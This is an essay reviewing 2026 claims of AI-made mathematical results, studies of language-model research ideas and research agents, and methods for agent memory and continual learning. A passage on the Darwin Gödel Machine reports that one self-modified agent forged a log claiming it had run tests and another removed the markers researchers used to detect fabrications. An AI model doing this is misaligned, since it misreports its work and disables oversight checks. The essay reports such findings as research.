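In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture of 1939 and credited Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as his collaborator. The conjecture is about maps given by polynomial formulas, such as the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches area or volume near each point, and for this map it equals 1 everywhere. The map has a polynomial inverse, which sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*). The conjecture was that a polynomial inverse exists whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere.

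The mathematician Andrew Blumberg thinks the counterexample shows little. There is indeed less to learn from it than from the unit distance result. To check such a counterexample, one computes the determinant and finds two points that the map sends to the same place, which rules out an inverse. Both steps are routine algebra. The formula settles a famous question, but it comes without an argument that connects two fields or could be applied to another problem. It also doesn't show whether the model found it through insight or a long search.

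### From single results to hundreds

At the end of July OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results from a version of its model Astra. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI said each problem cost less than $2,000 but did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without success. One paper improved the best known estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in 1,000 or more dimensions. Scientific American reports that its proof depends on an argument that a researcher named Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that the paper presented the argument as its own. Miller considers this plagiarism.

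On 8 September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI says it does not, because a vortex can intensify until the flow breaks down. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, OpenAI's agents worked for about 88 hours on the proof and another 17 on a version in Lean, and the Clay Institute said that the problem was "apparently" solved.

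Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the Lean version with OpenAI's paper and found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, no computer has checked the proof in the paper, and nobody has explained the proof in the Lean code.

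On 6 October, with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. By OpenAI's account, the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 78 of the results, or 21 per cent, were counterexamples, so Gowers's reason for relief in May no longer held.

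Lean had confirmed only a minority of the results. Hindustan Times (2026) reports Lean code for 127 problems, about a third, while Leech and colleagues report complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent, or about 156. OpenAI had promised to keep adding formal proofs, which may explain the difference. Leech and colleagues also point out that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

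The most striking paper, which is 199 pages long, concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 is that these zeros all have a real part of ½. Mathematicians already knew that the real parts lie between 0 and 1, but within that strip they could exclude zeros only from a region along each edge that narrows as the imaginary part grows. The paper claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The number of primes below *x* would then differ from the standard estimate by at most about *x* to the power 7/8. If the full hypothesis holds, the difference is at most about the square root of *x*. For *x* = 10¹⁶, these limits are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

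This paper does have a Lean proof, and its formal statement is only nine lines long, so it is unlikely to differ from the theorem in the paper. Number theorist Frank Calegari said that nobody had imagined anyone proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis.

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, thinks people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves. His doubt is about how the proofs were produced, which doesn't determine whether they are correct.

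### How often machines succeed

Wood complained in May that the unit distance result came without a record of all the times an AI had claimed a proof and been wrong. A few tests do have a known number of attempts:

| Test | Problems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67 from several fields | 23 slightly improved, 36 matched |
| First Proof, public models, February 2026 | 10 unpublished | 2 correct proofs |
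| Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős run | 68 open | 2 solved within a fixed budget |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 open | 372 solved or partly solved, by OpenAI's count |

The AlphaEvolve figures come from Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In the article, Javier Gómez-Serrano, who took part in the research, says that an expert could have matched any one of the improvements with a few months' work.

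The four rates are not comparable, since the problems and budgets differ and a small improvement is much easier than a full solution, but they do show that failure is normal. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9 per cent of its problems and, if the 63 per cent figure is right, fully solved about 6 per cent. OpenAI has not said which problems its model failed on, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have something in common. Epoch's run is more informative here because anyone can look at the 66 problems that the model did not solve.

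A low success rate matters little if attempts are cheap and checking is reliable. OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about eleven times that, or $1,100 to $11,000, which is less than a mathematician earns in a few months. Litt observes that people choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results have come from going through whole lists of questions and solving some of them. The AI approach works only where someone has already compiled such a list.

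Machines have also been useful as assistants to mathematicians. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) mentions Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model helped mathematicians solve five open problems through the normal chat window.

### The claims of late 2026

From late October the claims grew larger, and the checking fell further behind. On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. The first proves the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction, for any number of dimensions. The second disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the model's output for both so that experts could begin to study it. The third is a claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically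 sound. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides whether it is convincing, so outsiders cannot yet assess it.

On 20 November Alpöge, by then a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. On the same day he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean with no conventional paper. A day later, independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had accepted every step. The proof could be wrong only if all of those checkers have unnoticed bugs or the code states something other than the hypothesis, so it has much stronger support than most of the October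 results.

The achievement surprised people who follow the field. Forecasters with good records had put the chance of anyone solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year at 10 per cent, and Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. But it is unclear how much of the work Claude did. According to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, which leaves open who led before that. Mathematicians are also studying a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

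Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This 1979 conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, holds that some easily defined polynomials cannot be computed efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that both proofs have Lean versions and that three independent checking programs had accepted Anthropic's. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that no human mathematician had yet checked its work.

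On 24 November OpenAI added nine papers. One claims that the exponent ω for matrix multiplication, whose upper bound AlphaEvolve had helped to lower slightly, is exactly 2.25. Doubling the size of two large matrices would then multiply the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the usual method. Another claims a faster Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners use constantly. It would take about *n*√(log *n*) steps instead of *n* log *n*. For a million data points, that would cut the number of steps by a factor of about 4.5, not counting the extra work in each step.

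The main claims of both papers have Lean versions. *Math*, from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, cites a 1 December Scientific American report that the matrix proof had not yet been fully verified and that its algorithms were impractical.

### What was new in each result

Some of these results, such as the Jacobian counterexample and AlphaEvolve's better constructions, provided a new answer and little else. The Riemann proof, by contrast, established what most mathematicians already believed, so any new ideas must be in the proof itself.

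Bloom, one of the nine, asks of any AI proof whether it has taught us something new about the problem, and for the unit distance proof his answer is "a moderated yes". Number theory is evidently more useful for studying arrangements of points than anyone suspected, but the proof introduced no new geometric tools.

New methods are harder to identify, because somebody has to read the proof first. The October paper on the zeta function proves a new sieve (a technique for counting primes), but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and one early reader saw little in it that was original. Tao had said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof should need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he is right, the 17 million lines of proof contain one or the other, but this is an inference from the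 difficulty of the problem and can't be confirmed until people understand the proof. Root.cz reports that many of the November results share a framework from the geometry of tensors (tables of numbers with more than two dimensions) and concludes that AI is now creating general mathematical tools. If experts agree, the framework would be the best candidate so far for a transformational invention by a machine.

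People posed the question in every case above. A model does generate smaller questions while working toward an answer. To disprove Erdős's conjecture, for instance, it had to work out which towers of number fields would serve. But nobody has yet shown a machine posing a problem that mathematicians then adopted as important. Gowers expects AI to become good soon at posing such problems, building theories and framing definitions.

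### Solutions without understanding

Soon after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists published an open letter criticizing how AI companies treat mathematics. They argued that companies use open problems as a benchmark for new models, and so risk closing lines of inquiry early without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI, in a statement that Tao shared (Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*).

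The history of mathematics gives the complaint a solid basis. Failed attempts on famous problems have often produced more mathematics than the solutions did, and a proof found before anyone has developed the surrounding theory may remove the reason to develop it. But the unit distance proof led Sawin to a better bound within days and gave number theorists a reason to look at other geometric problems. The proof was also short. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks a longer one would have been harder to check because fewer people would have given their time. Many of the October papers run to more than 100 pages.

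OpenAI responded by consulting an independent advisory group of nine mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, set up procedures for corrections and citations, and promised to pay for conferences where people can work through the proofs. Leech and colleagues note that those ten results are also the only ones published with the prompts that produced them. The advisory group says that its involvement is not an endorsement of the results and that publication is only a first step towards human understanding. Martin Hairer, a member of the group who also signed the medallists' letter, says that the importance of a problem depends in the end on the new lines of research it opens.

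Machines have begun to explore some of those avenues before people catch up. Four other papers in the October release cite the zeta function paper. Another paper claims to prove that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, which would settle Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. Its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed either result, and an error in one would leave a gap in the proof.

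## Machine ideas in laboratory science and AI research

Most fields have no tool like Lean for checking ideas. A proposed drug or training method can look convincing on paper and still fail, and finding out may take months of experiments. Much of the evidence on machine ideas in these fields therefore comes from experts' ratings. The ideas looked much less impressive than those ratings suggested once researchers carried them out or checked where they had come from.

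### Ratings of ideas on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in language technology to propose one project each, on topics such as reducing social bias in language models. The projects had to be about prompting, or improving the instructions given to a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, proposed projects on the same topics. Many of its ideas were near-duplicates, and after these were removed, it ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style so that the writing would not reveal the source.

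Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 reviews. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the machine ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The machine ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, and the overall scores were almost equal, at 4.85 for the machine ideas and 4.68 for the human ones. Si also selected 49 of Claude's ideas by hand, and these scored 5.34 overall. Claude had ranked only 17 of them at the top, so it had probably produced better ideas than the ones it ranked highest.

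The human ideas were not the researchers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 researchers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the researchers ranked their submitted idea in about the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas. The reviewers also agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on the best and worst ideas 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 66 to 72 per cent for reviewers of finished papers at major conferences. Averages over hundreds of reviews can still reveal a real difference between human and machine ideas, but the difference may be in how exciting the ideas sound. Reviewers' overall scores closely followed their ratings for excitement (a correlation of 0.85) and were hardly related to their ratings for feasibility (0.10).

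### What happened when people carried them out

For a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to turn these ideas into finished projects. Each received a random idea on a topic they had chosen, without knowing whether a person or Claude had written it. They could change details of the experiments but not the method. Nineteen carried out human ideas and 24 machine ideas. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers on their results. Then 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

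| Average score, 1–10 | Machine ideas, on paper | Machine ideas, carried out | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The machine ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and the machine ideas lost their lead. They ended up below the human ideas on all four, but with only 43 projects that difference could be chance, so it is still unclear whether the human ideas were better.

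The main reason seems to be that reviewers of a written idea tend to assume it will work. One reviewer called a machine idea exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. After the experiments, nearly every reviewer considered how well the method had performed, and many noticed problems that had not been apparent in the proposal, such as high computing costs or a missing comparison with earlier methods. Claude was also worse at keeping its plans affordable. Six of its proposals called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to rate the results, but the researchers used automatic ratings instead to save money. Leaving out those six projects does not change the result.

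Ratings of the written ideas only weakly predicted their ratings after execution. Among the machine ideas, those rated most exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting than the others afterward. Using the first ratings to choose which machine ideas to fund would therefore have helped little. These results come from one 2024 model and small projects about prompting, so they may not hold for newer models or other kinds of research.

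### Copying

An idea can also score well for novelty because the reviewer doesn't know the paper it came from. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and told them to assume the documents were copied. Thirty-six were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi produced with Si's program and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other 14 were examples that earlier projects had published to show what their systems could do.

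The experts rated similarity to earlier research from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that each part of the method corresponded to a part of one or two existing papers, and a 4 meant that much of the method was a mixture of two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. The authors confirmed a score of 5 for seven documents and 4 for five, together 24 per cent of the total. The figure was 36 per cent when cases in which the authors could not be reached were included.

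One of the copies, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", was a showcase example from the 2024 comparison. It proposes a way to estimate how unsure a language model is, and its steps match those of a 2023 paper one for one, but the vocabulary is different. For example, the earlier paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how similar the model's answers are to each other, became a "resonance graph". The experts who reviewed such proposals in 2024 had not been asked to look for a source.

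Software often misses copied research ideas when they have been reworded. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 89 per cent of the copies when given both documents, but only 51 per cent when it had to search for the original. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the copies in a sample of 36. The main difficulty is finding the source, which is harder when the vocabulary has been changed.

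Telling experts to presume copying may have led them to overestimate it, and in four cases the original authors lowered the score by two points or more. The lack of a similar search of human proposals is a bigger weakness. People also reinvent methods without knowing it, and there is no human figure to compare with the 24 per cent. The documents that scored 4 are also less clear-cut than the direct copies, since they combine existing methods, as most patented inventions do. Failing to cite the sources is a more serious fault than combining them, because it makes the result look more original than it is.

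### What newer models propose

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, tested nine more recent models. They collected 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and from *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers all the natural sciences. For each paper they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to it. They gave the models the titles and abstracts of these works, asked for a new idea, and compared it with what the human authors had done.

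The models proposed connecting existing work more often than human researchers did. Between 47 and 64 per cent of the machine ideas, depending on the model, started from the observation that two lines of research were separate and needed to be connected, compared with 12 per cent of the human papers. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main contribution in 23 to 39 per cent of machine ideas and 5 per cent of human ones. The human researchers more often explained something, measured something or showed how a method fails. The pattern held in both machine learning and the natural sciences.

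This seems to support the complaint that machines only recombine, but the comparison favours the human authors in two ways. The models were told to identify gaps across the papers they were given, which invites ideas about connecting those papers. The human ideas had also survived months of work and peer review, whereas the machine ideas were first attempts. A fairer comparison would use the first ideas people wrote down. Taken one at a time, the best machine ideas looked about as precise as the human ones. An automatic rating of how precisely each idea identified the obstacle to progress gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an average of 2.60 out of 3 and the human papers 2.56.

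*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, October 2026) measures how much help a model needs to arrive at an idea that people later published. The method resembles Twenty Questions. The model asks a multiple-choice question about the unknown paper and gives each possible answer a probability. A second model, which has read a summary of the paper, picks the right answer. If that answer had probability *p*, it counts as −log₂ *p* bits of help. For example, a model that gave "computer vision" a probability of 0.30 receives 1.74 bits of help if that is the paper's field. The questions continue until the model proposes an idea that a third model accepts as essentially the same as the paper's.

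The total of *K* bits gives a lower bound on the model's chance of finding the idea without a guide. If the model chose answers at random according to its own probabilities, it would follow the same path with a probability of 2 to the power −*K*, which is the product of all the *p*s.

Across 87 prominent deep-learning papers from May to September 2026, the median paper required 69.9 bits with Claude Fable 5.1, 70.4 with Claude Opus 5 and 71.6 with GPT-6 Astra. Choosing among the three at random lowered the median to 55.8 bits, because different papers were easy for different models. This is further evidence that using several companies' models helps against shared blind spots.

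Seventy bits corresponds to a chance of at least about one in 10²¹ of arriving at one particular paper out of all the papers that somebody might write. A human researcher would also be very unlikely to guess a stranger's next project, so without a figure for human experts, nobody can say whether 70 bits is a lot. The number is not comparable with Gowers's estimates for proofs, because a mathematician who receives hints already knows the problem, whereas Opus 5 needed an average of about 15 of its 72 bits to find the field and the type of contribution. It needed another 44 for keywords naming concepts missing from its draft, many of which it had not offered as possible answers.

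The method is more informative about changes between models. GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3, two openly available models, share the same initial training on text and differ only in their later training. On a looser test, which required only the right research direction, the later training reduced the median from 100.6 to 53.4 bits. This improvement is evidence against the idea that later training only makes models repeat their favourite answers, which should have made them worse at reaching unfamiliar ideas. However, Wen and colleagues point out that their measure does not test whether a model can identify which ideas will work. A model could assign a reasonable probability to every good idea and still be unable to distinguish the good ideas from the bad ones.

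Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepInnovator*, tried to train a model with 14 billion weights for this directly, using published papers in place of a verifier. The model reads summaries of the works that a real paper cited, drafts an idea and revises it several times. A scoring model compares each draft with the idea in the real paper, and the reward is the improvement from one draft to the next. A separate model writes the criticism, so the model in training cannot raise its score by echoing the critic. After training on about 1,000 papers, it beat untrained models in 81 to 94 per cent of comparisons. The ideas were again judged as written, without being tested. The training also rewards matching what researchers did next, so it may teach a model to predict their ideas better than to produce unexpected ones.

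### Whole projects

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested more than ideas. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model itself, further credits for experiments, and free use of the internet. The original researchers then graded its papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6, giving the first a 2 and the second a 1, both clear rejections.

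The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People stepped in only for logistical matters, such as a bug in the surrounding software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. This surprised the researchers Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, because nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

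The agents also started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the ones the original authors had first tried. They tested the most ambitious ones on small or artificial data sets and gave them up within about ten hours when they failed. The agent working on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six statistics of its own design. When none worked, it presented this as evidence that the model's internal workings held no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the inference "a huge leap".

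Criticism did not help the agents much. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it noticed many of the flaws that the human graders later found most damaging. But it listed them next to minor complaints, and the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of running the new experiments they needed. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

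The agents showed more honesty than good judgement. Kirgis and colleagues found no attempt in the logs to hide or misrepresent results, and the agents even dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The original authors were also interested in a minor result in one paper, about whether training a model on a harmful style of writing makes it behave badly in general.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own way of answering the question, and some of them co-wrote the evaluation. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same faults, and both papers broke the conference's page limit, a fault that doesn't depend on the graders' judgment. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

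Results from ordinary peer review look better for machines. Sakana AI built the AI Scientist, a system that produces research papers from idea to manuscript. According to Kirgis and colleagues, reviewers for a workshop at a 2025 conference assessed three papers by a second version of the system without knowing who wrote them. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it by prior agreement. But workshops have lower standards than main conferences, where peer review is itself unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, each rejected about half of those the other accepted.

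Other evaluations of the AI Scientist are less favourable. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) mentions an independent evaluation in which 42 per cent of the system's experiments failed because of coding errors. Gupta and Pruthi examined ten papers that Sakana's researchers had published as examples of the first version's work, and in three of them, other researchers confirmed substantial copying from their own earlier papers. Opus 4.8's results suggest that newer models have largely overcome the coding errors, but neither Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.6 Sol overcame the weakness in research judgement.

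Agents do much better at AI research when a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts or an earlier human result, for example at shortening the training time of a small language model. In another experiment, agents working in parallel looked for better ways to train a strong model with the help of a weaker one, and reportedly did better than humans in a limited comparison. No one knows how much of AI research consists of such tasks.

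### Tests outside the computer

In biology and chemistry, experiments can verify a machine's ideas, but they are slow and expensive. Si and colleagues mention two systems from 2025 that proposed new uses for existing drugs and new targets for treatment. These proposals held up in laboratory studies, but Si and colleagues note that such projects had the resources to test only one or two ideas each. Such successes show that a system can produce a good idea, but not how often it does, because nobody knows how the untested ideas would have done.

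IO+ reports that the historian Mark Humphries asked GPT-6.2 Astra who had made an unsigned 1808 sketchbook of a journey from Montreal to Fort William. Many people travelled that route, so the drawings alone did not identify the artist. The model named a French aristocrat, Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, and located a travel journal of his that a doctoral thesis had cited in 2014. Humphries found that the handwriting and the descriptions of the journey matched. A Claude model also named Rohan-Chabot but did not find the journal. This was a good test because the handwriting was further evidence that could have shown the answer to be wrong.

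A more ambitious case shows how hard it can be to assign credit. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity. He had worked extensively with GPT-6 Astra, using computing power that OpenAI supplied. According to IO+, he claims to get finite answers from calculations that normally give infinity, and recovers the known formula for a black hole's entropy. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that he attributes to the use of AI, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the paper a "publicity stunt".

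If the theory turns out to be right, dividing the credit would require knowing what Chandrasekaran told Astra at the start, which of its suggestions he rejected, and who proposed the steps that made the calculation work. Astra processed about 400 million fragments of text for the project, but that number measures effort and is little help in determining who had the ideas. Credit for the unit distance proof was much easier to divide, because OpenAI's staff supplied a problem that was already public and the model returned a complete argument. In a long collaboration, the person may do most of the work of choosing which ideas to keep, and the finished paper may not show it.

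### Why mathematics looks different

Some of the contrast with mathematics comes from differences between the fields. OpenAI's model could fail on most mathematical problems without much loss because each attempt took little effort. A researcher needed about 100 hours to carry out one of Claude's ideas about prompting. At the 6 per cent success rate of OpenAI's model in October, each success would take some 1,700 hours of skilled work, about a year for one person. A chemist or biologist would also have to pay for materials and equipment. A machine with the same talent in both settings would therefore look much less inventive in a laboratory than in mathematics.

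Mathematicians also know what would count as an answer. Erdős's conjecture had a definite meaning, and a valid counterexample disproved it. People also gave the agents in the NeurIPS projects their questions, but the agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer those questions, how much they needed, and whether a failed experiment meant that the idea was bad or only that the test was too small.

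The fields cannot explain everything, because human researchers work in them under the same conditions. The researchers who wrote the NeurIPS papers had no verifier either. They had months where the agents had days, but lack of time did not stop the agents, which abandoned their best hypotheses on the first day and had money left at the end. A careful student whose experiment is too small to settle a question usually runs a bigger one. This fault comes from the machines, as does at least part of their preference for ideas that connect existing work.

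The agents may have failed with open questions because reinforcement learning mostly uses scored tasks, which give models little practice at deciding when unscored work is good enough. This would also fit the agents' success at speeding up training, but two projects are too few to establish it. The people who ran those projects disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgement, or stuck to their first conclusions.

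## How machines keep and build on what they learn

The Claude model that worked on the NeurIPS questions was no better at research when it finished. Its weights had not changed, and its findings were in its files and context window. A doctoral student who had gone through the same failed experiments would have remembered them in the next project. Accumulation, the third step of inventing, depends on what a system keeps from one piece of work to the next and whether it can use it.

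### The context window

The simplest place for a model to keep new information is its context window. Instructions, documents, test results and the model's own reasoning go in word for word, and the model can use a new fact in its next sentence without further training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about 2 million fragments of text, or roughly 25 novels.

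The model loses all of this when the session ends. Long texts also require a lot of computation because the model compares each fragment with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. Models tend to use very long texts less well than short ones.

An agent that works for days fills its context window many times. The usual solution was to replace the old text with a summary, then later to summarise the summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that each round can lose details, such as why a repair failed. Losing these details can hinder an inventor, because the reason an attempt failed often suggests what to try next. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental alternative in its programming agent, Codex. The model keeps notes from one window to the next and can search the old windows, so it can find a test result missing from its notes.

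### Notes and retrieval

An agent can also keep notes between sessions. It writes short texts to a store outside the model, and software later finds those that look relevant and adds them to the context window. An early example is *CLIN* (2023), an agent that did tasks such as growing a plant in the simulated world ScienceWorld. After each trial it wrote down what it had learned, while its weights stayed fixed. On repeated trials it beat Reflexion, an earlier agent that also reflected on its mistakes, by 23 points. Notes from earlier tasks raised its first-attempt score on new tasks by 13 points.

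Any learner has to take in new things without damaging what it already knows, a conflict researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that storing memories outside the model only moves this conflict into retrieval. An agent that saves everything soon has duplicate and contradictory notes, which make the good ones harder to find.

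*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that repairs code and found that instructions learned from one family of tasks could hurt its work on another. When the agent retrieved only instructions from the same family, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger test with 27 sequences of tasks, separate memories beat one shared memory by 0.063 and a memory that never changed by 0.055. The shared memory therefore scored 0.008 lower than learning nothing.

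### Libraries of programs

An agent can also save working programs. In 2023 an agent called Voyager, which used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, wrote a small program for each new skill, stored it once it had worked, and reused old programs in new ones. A library of Lean proofs grows in the same way, since anyone can use a proved theorem without proving it again. Such a library loses no detail, but it holds only what somebody can write as a procedure and test. Nobody has a program for noticing that an experiment was too small, an ability the NeurIPS agents lacked.

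The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues built in 2025, keeps an archive of versions of itself. Each version is a programming agent, made of a fixed language model and the code around it, such as its tools for editing files. The system picks a version from the archive, gives it records of its failures, and has it rewrite its own code. The system then scores the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. Over 80 rounds, the best version's success rate on real software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

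The archive keeps mediocre versions too, because a version that scores worse than its parent can have better descendants, and the ancestors of the best agent included some like that. When the researchers let only the original agent write the changes, the system improved less. That is some evidence that later versions had become better at making improvements, as well as better at the test. (Some writers expect rapid growth from a loop of this kind.)

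But the language model inside the system never changed, which limits how much the system can improve by adding new tools. The score could also be an unreliable guide to improvement. One version forged a log to show that it had run tests, and another, which was supposed to reduce such fabrications, removed the markers that the researchers used to detect them.

Later systems changed how the archive works. The Huxley–Gödel Machine (2025) rates a version by how well its descendants do, since a version that scores well may not lead to better ones. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the system rewrite the procedure that produces the changes, which the original had kept mostly fixed. Wang (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, found that improvements to an agent added up over successive rounds only if the process kept new changes from breaking what already worked. That finding comes from a technical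 report by a company, RELAI, and needs independent confirmation, but it is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' result.

### Small add-on weights

Text in a context window takes up room every time the model uses it. Weights do not, so it would be useful to turn a document into weights. The most popular way to add a little knowledge without touching the main weights is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

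*W*′ = *W* + α*BA*

where *B* is a tall, narrow table, *A* is a short, wide one, and α sets the strength of the change. Suppose *W* has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, or 4 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, they have only 32,000 numbers between them. Removing the add-on restores the original model exactly.

Making an add-on normally takes a round of training for each document. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to write the add-on directly. They had a small language model answer questions with a document in its input, then adjusted the second network until the language model gave similar answers with only the add-on. After training on many documents, the second network could read a new one and produce an add-on in under a second, compared with 40 seconds or more for ordinary training.

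On a standard reading test, the language model with the add-on scored 82.5 per cent of what it scored when it could read the passage directly. On two tests that need more reasoning about the passage, the figures were about 66 and 91 per cent. The method also let the model use information from text too long for its context window. The model could read about 8,000 fragments of text at once, but it could recall a number hidden among 40,000 fragments that the second network had read in pieces.

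The add-on therefore holds a lossy copy of the document's contents, and it grows with the document because each piece adds its own rows and columns. Charakorn and colleagues also suspect that the add-on biases the model towards treating every later question as if it were about the document. But an inventor needs facts to come to mind while working on something else. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* proposes a test for this, ImprintBench, which checks whether a system brings up a new fact when the fact is only indirectly relevant, combines it with older knowledge, and drops beliefs that the fact has made out of date.

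Add-ons are also poorly suited to large changes of skill. Transformer compares them to sticky notes in a cookbook, which would be a clumsy way to turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

### Changing the main weights

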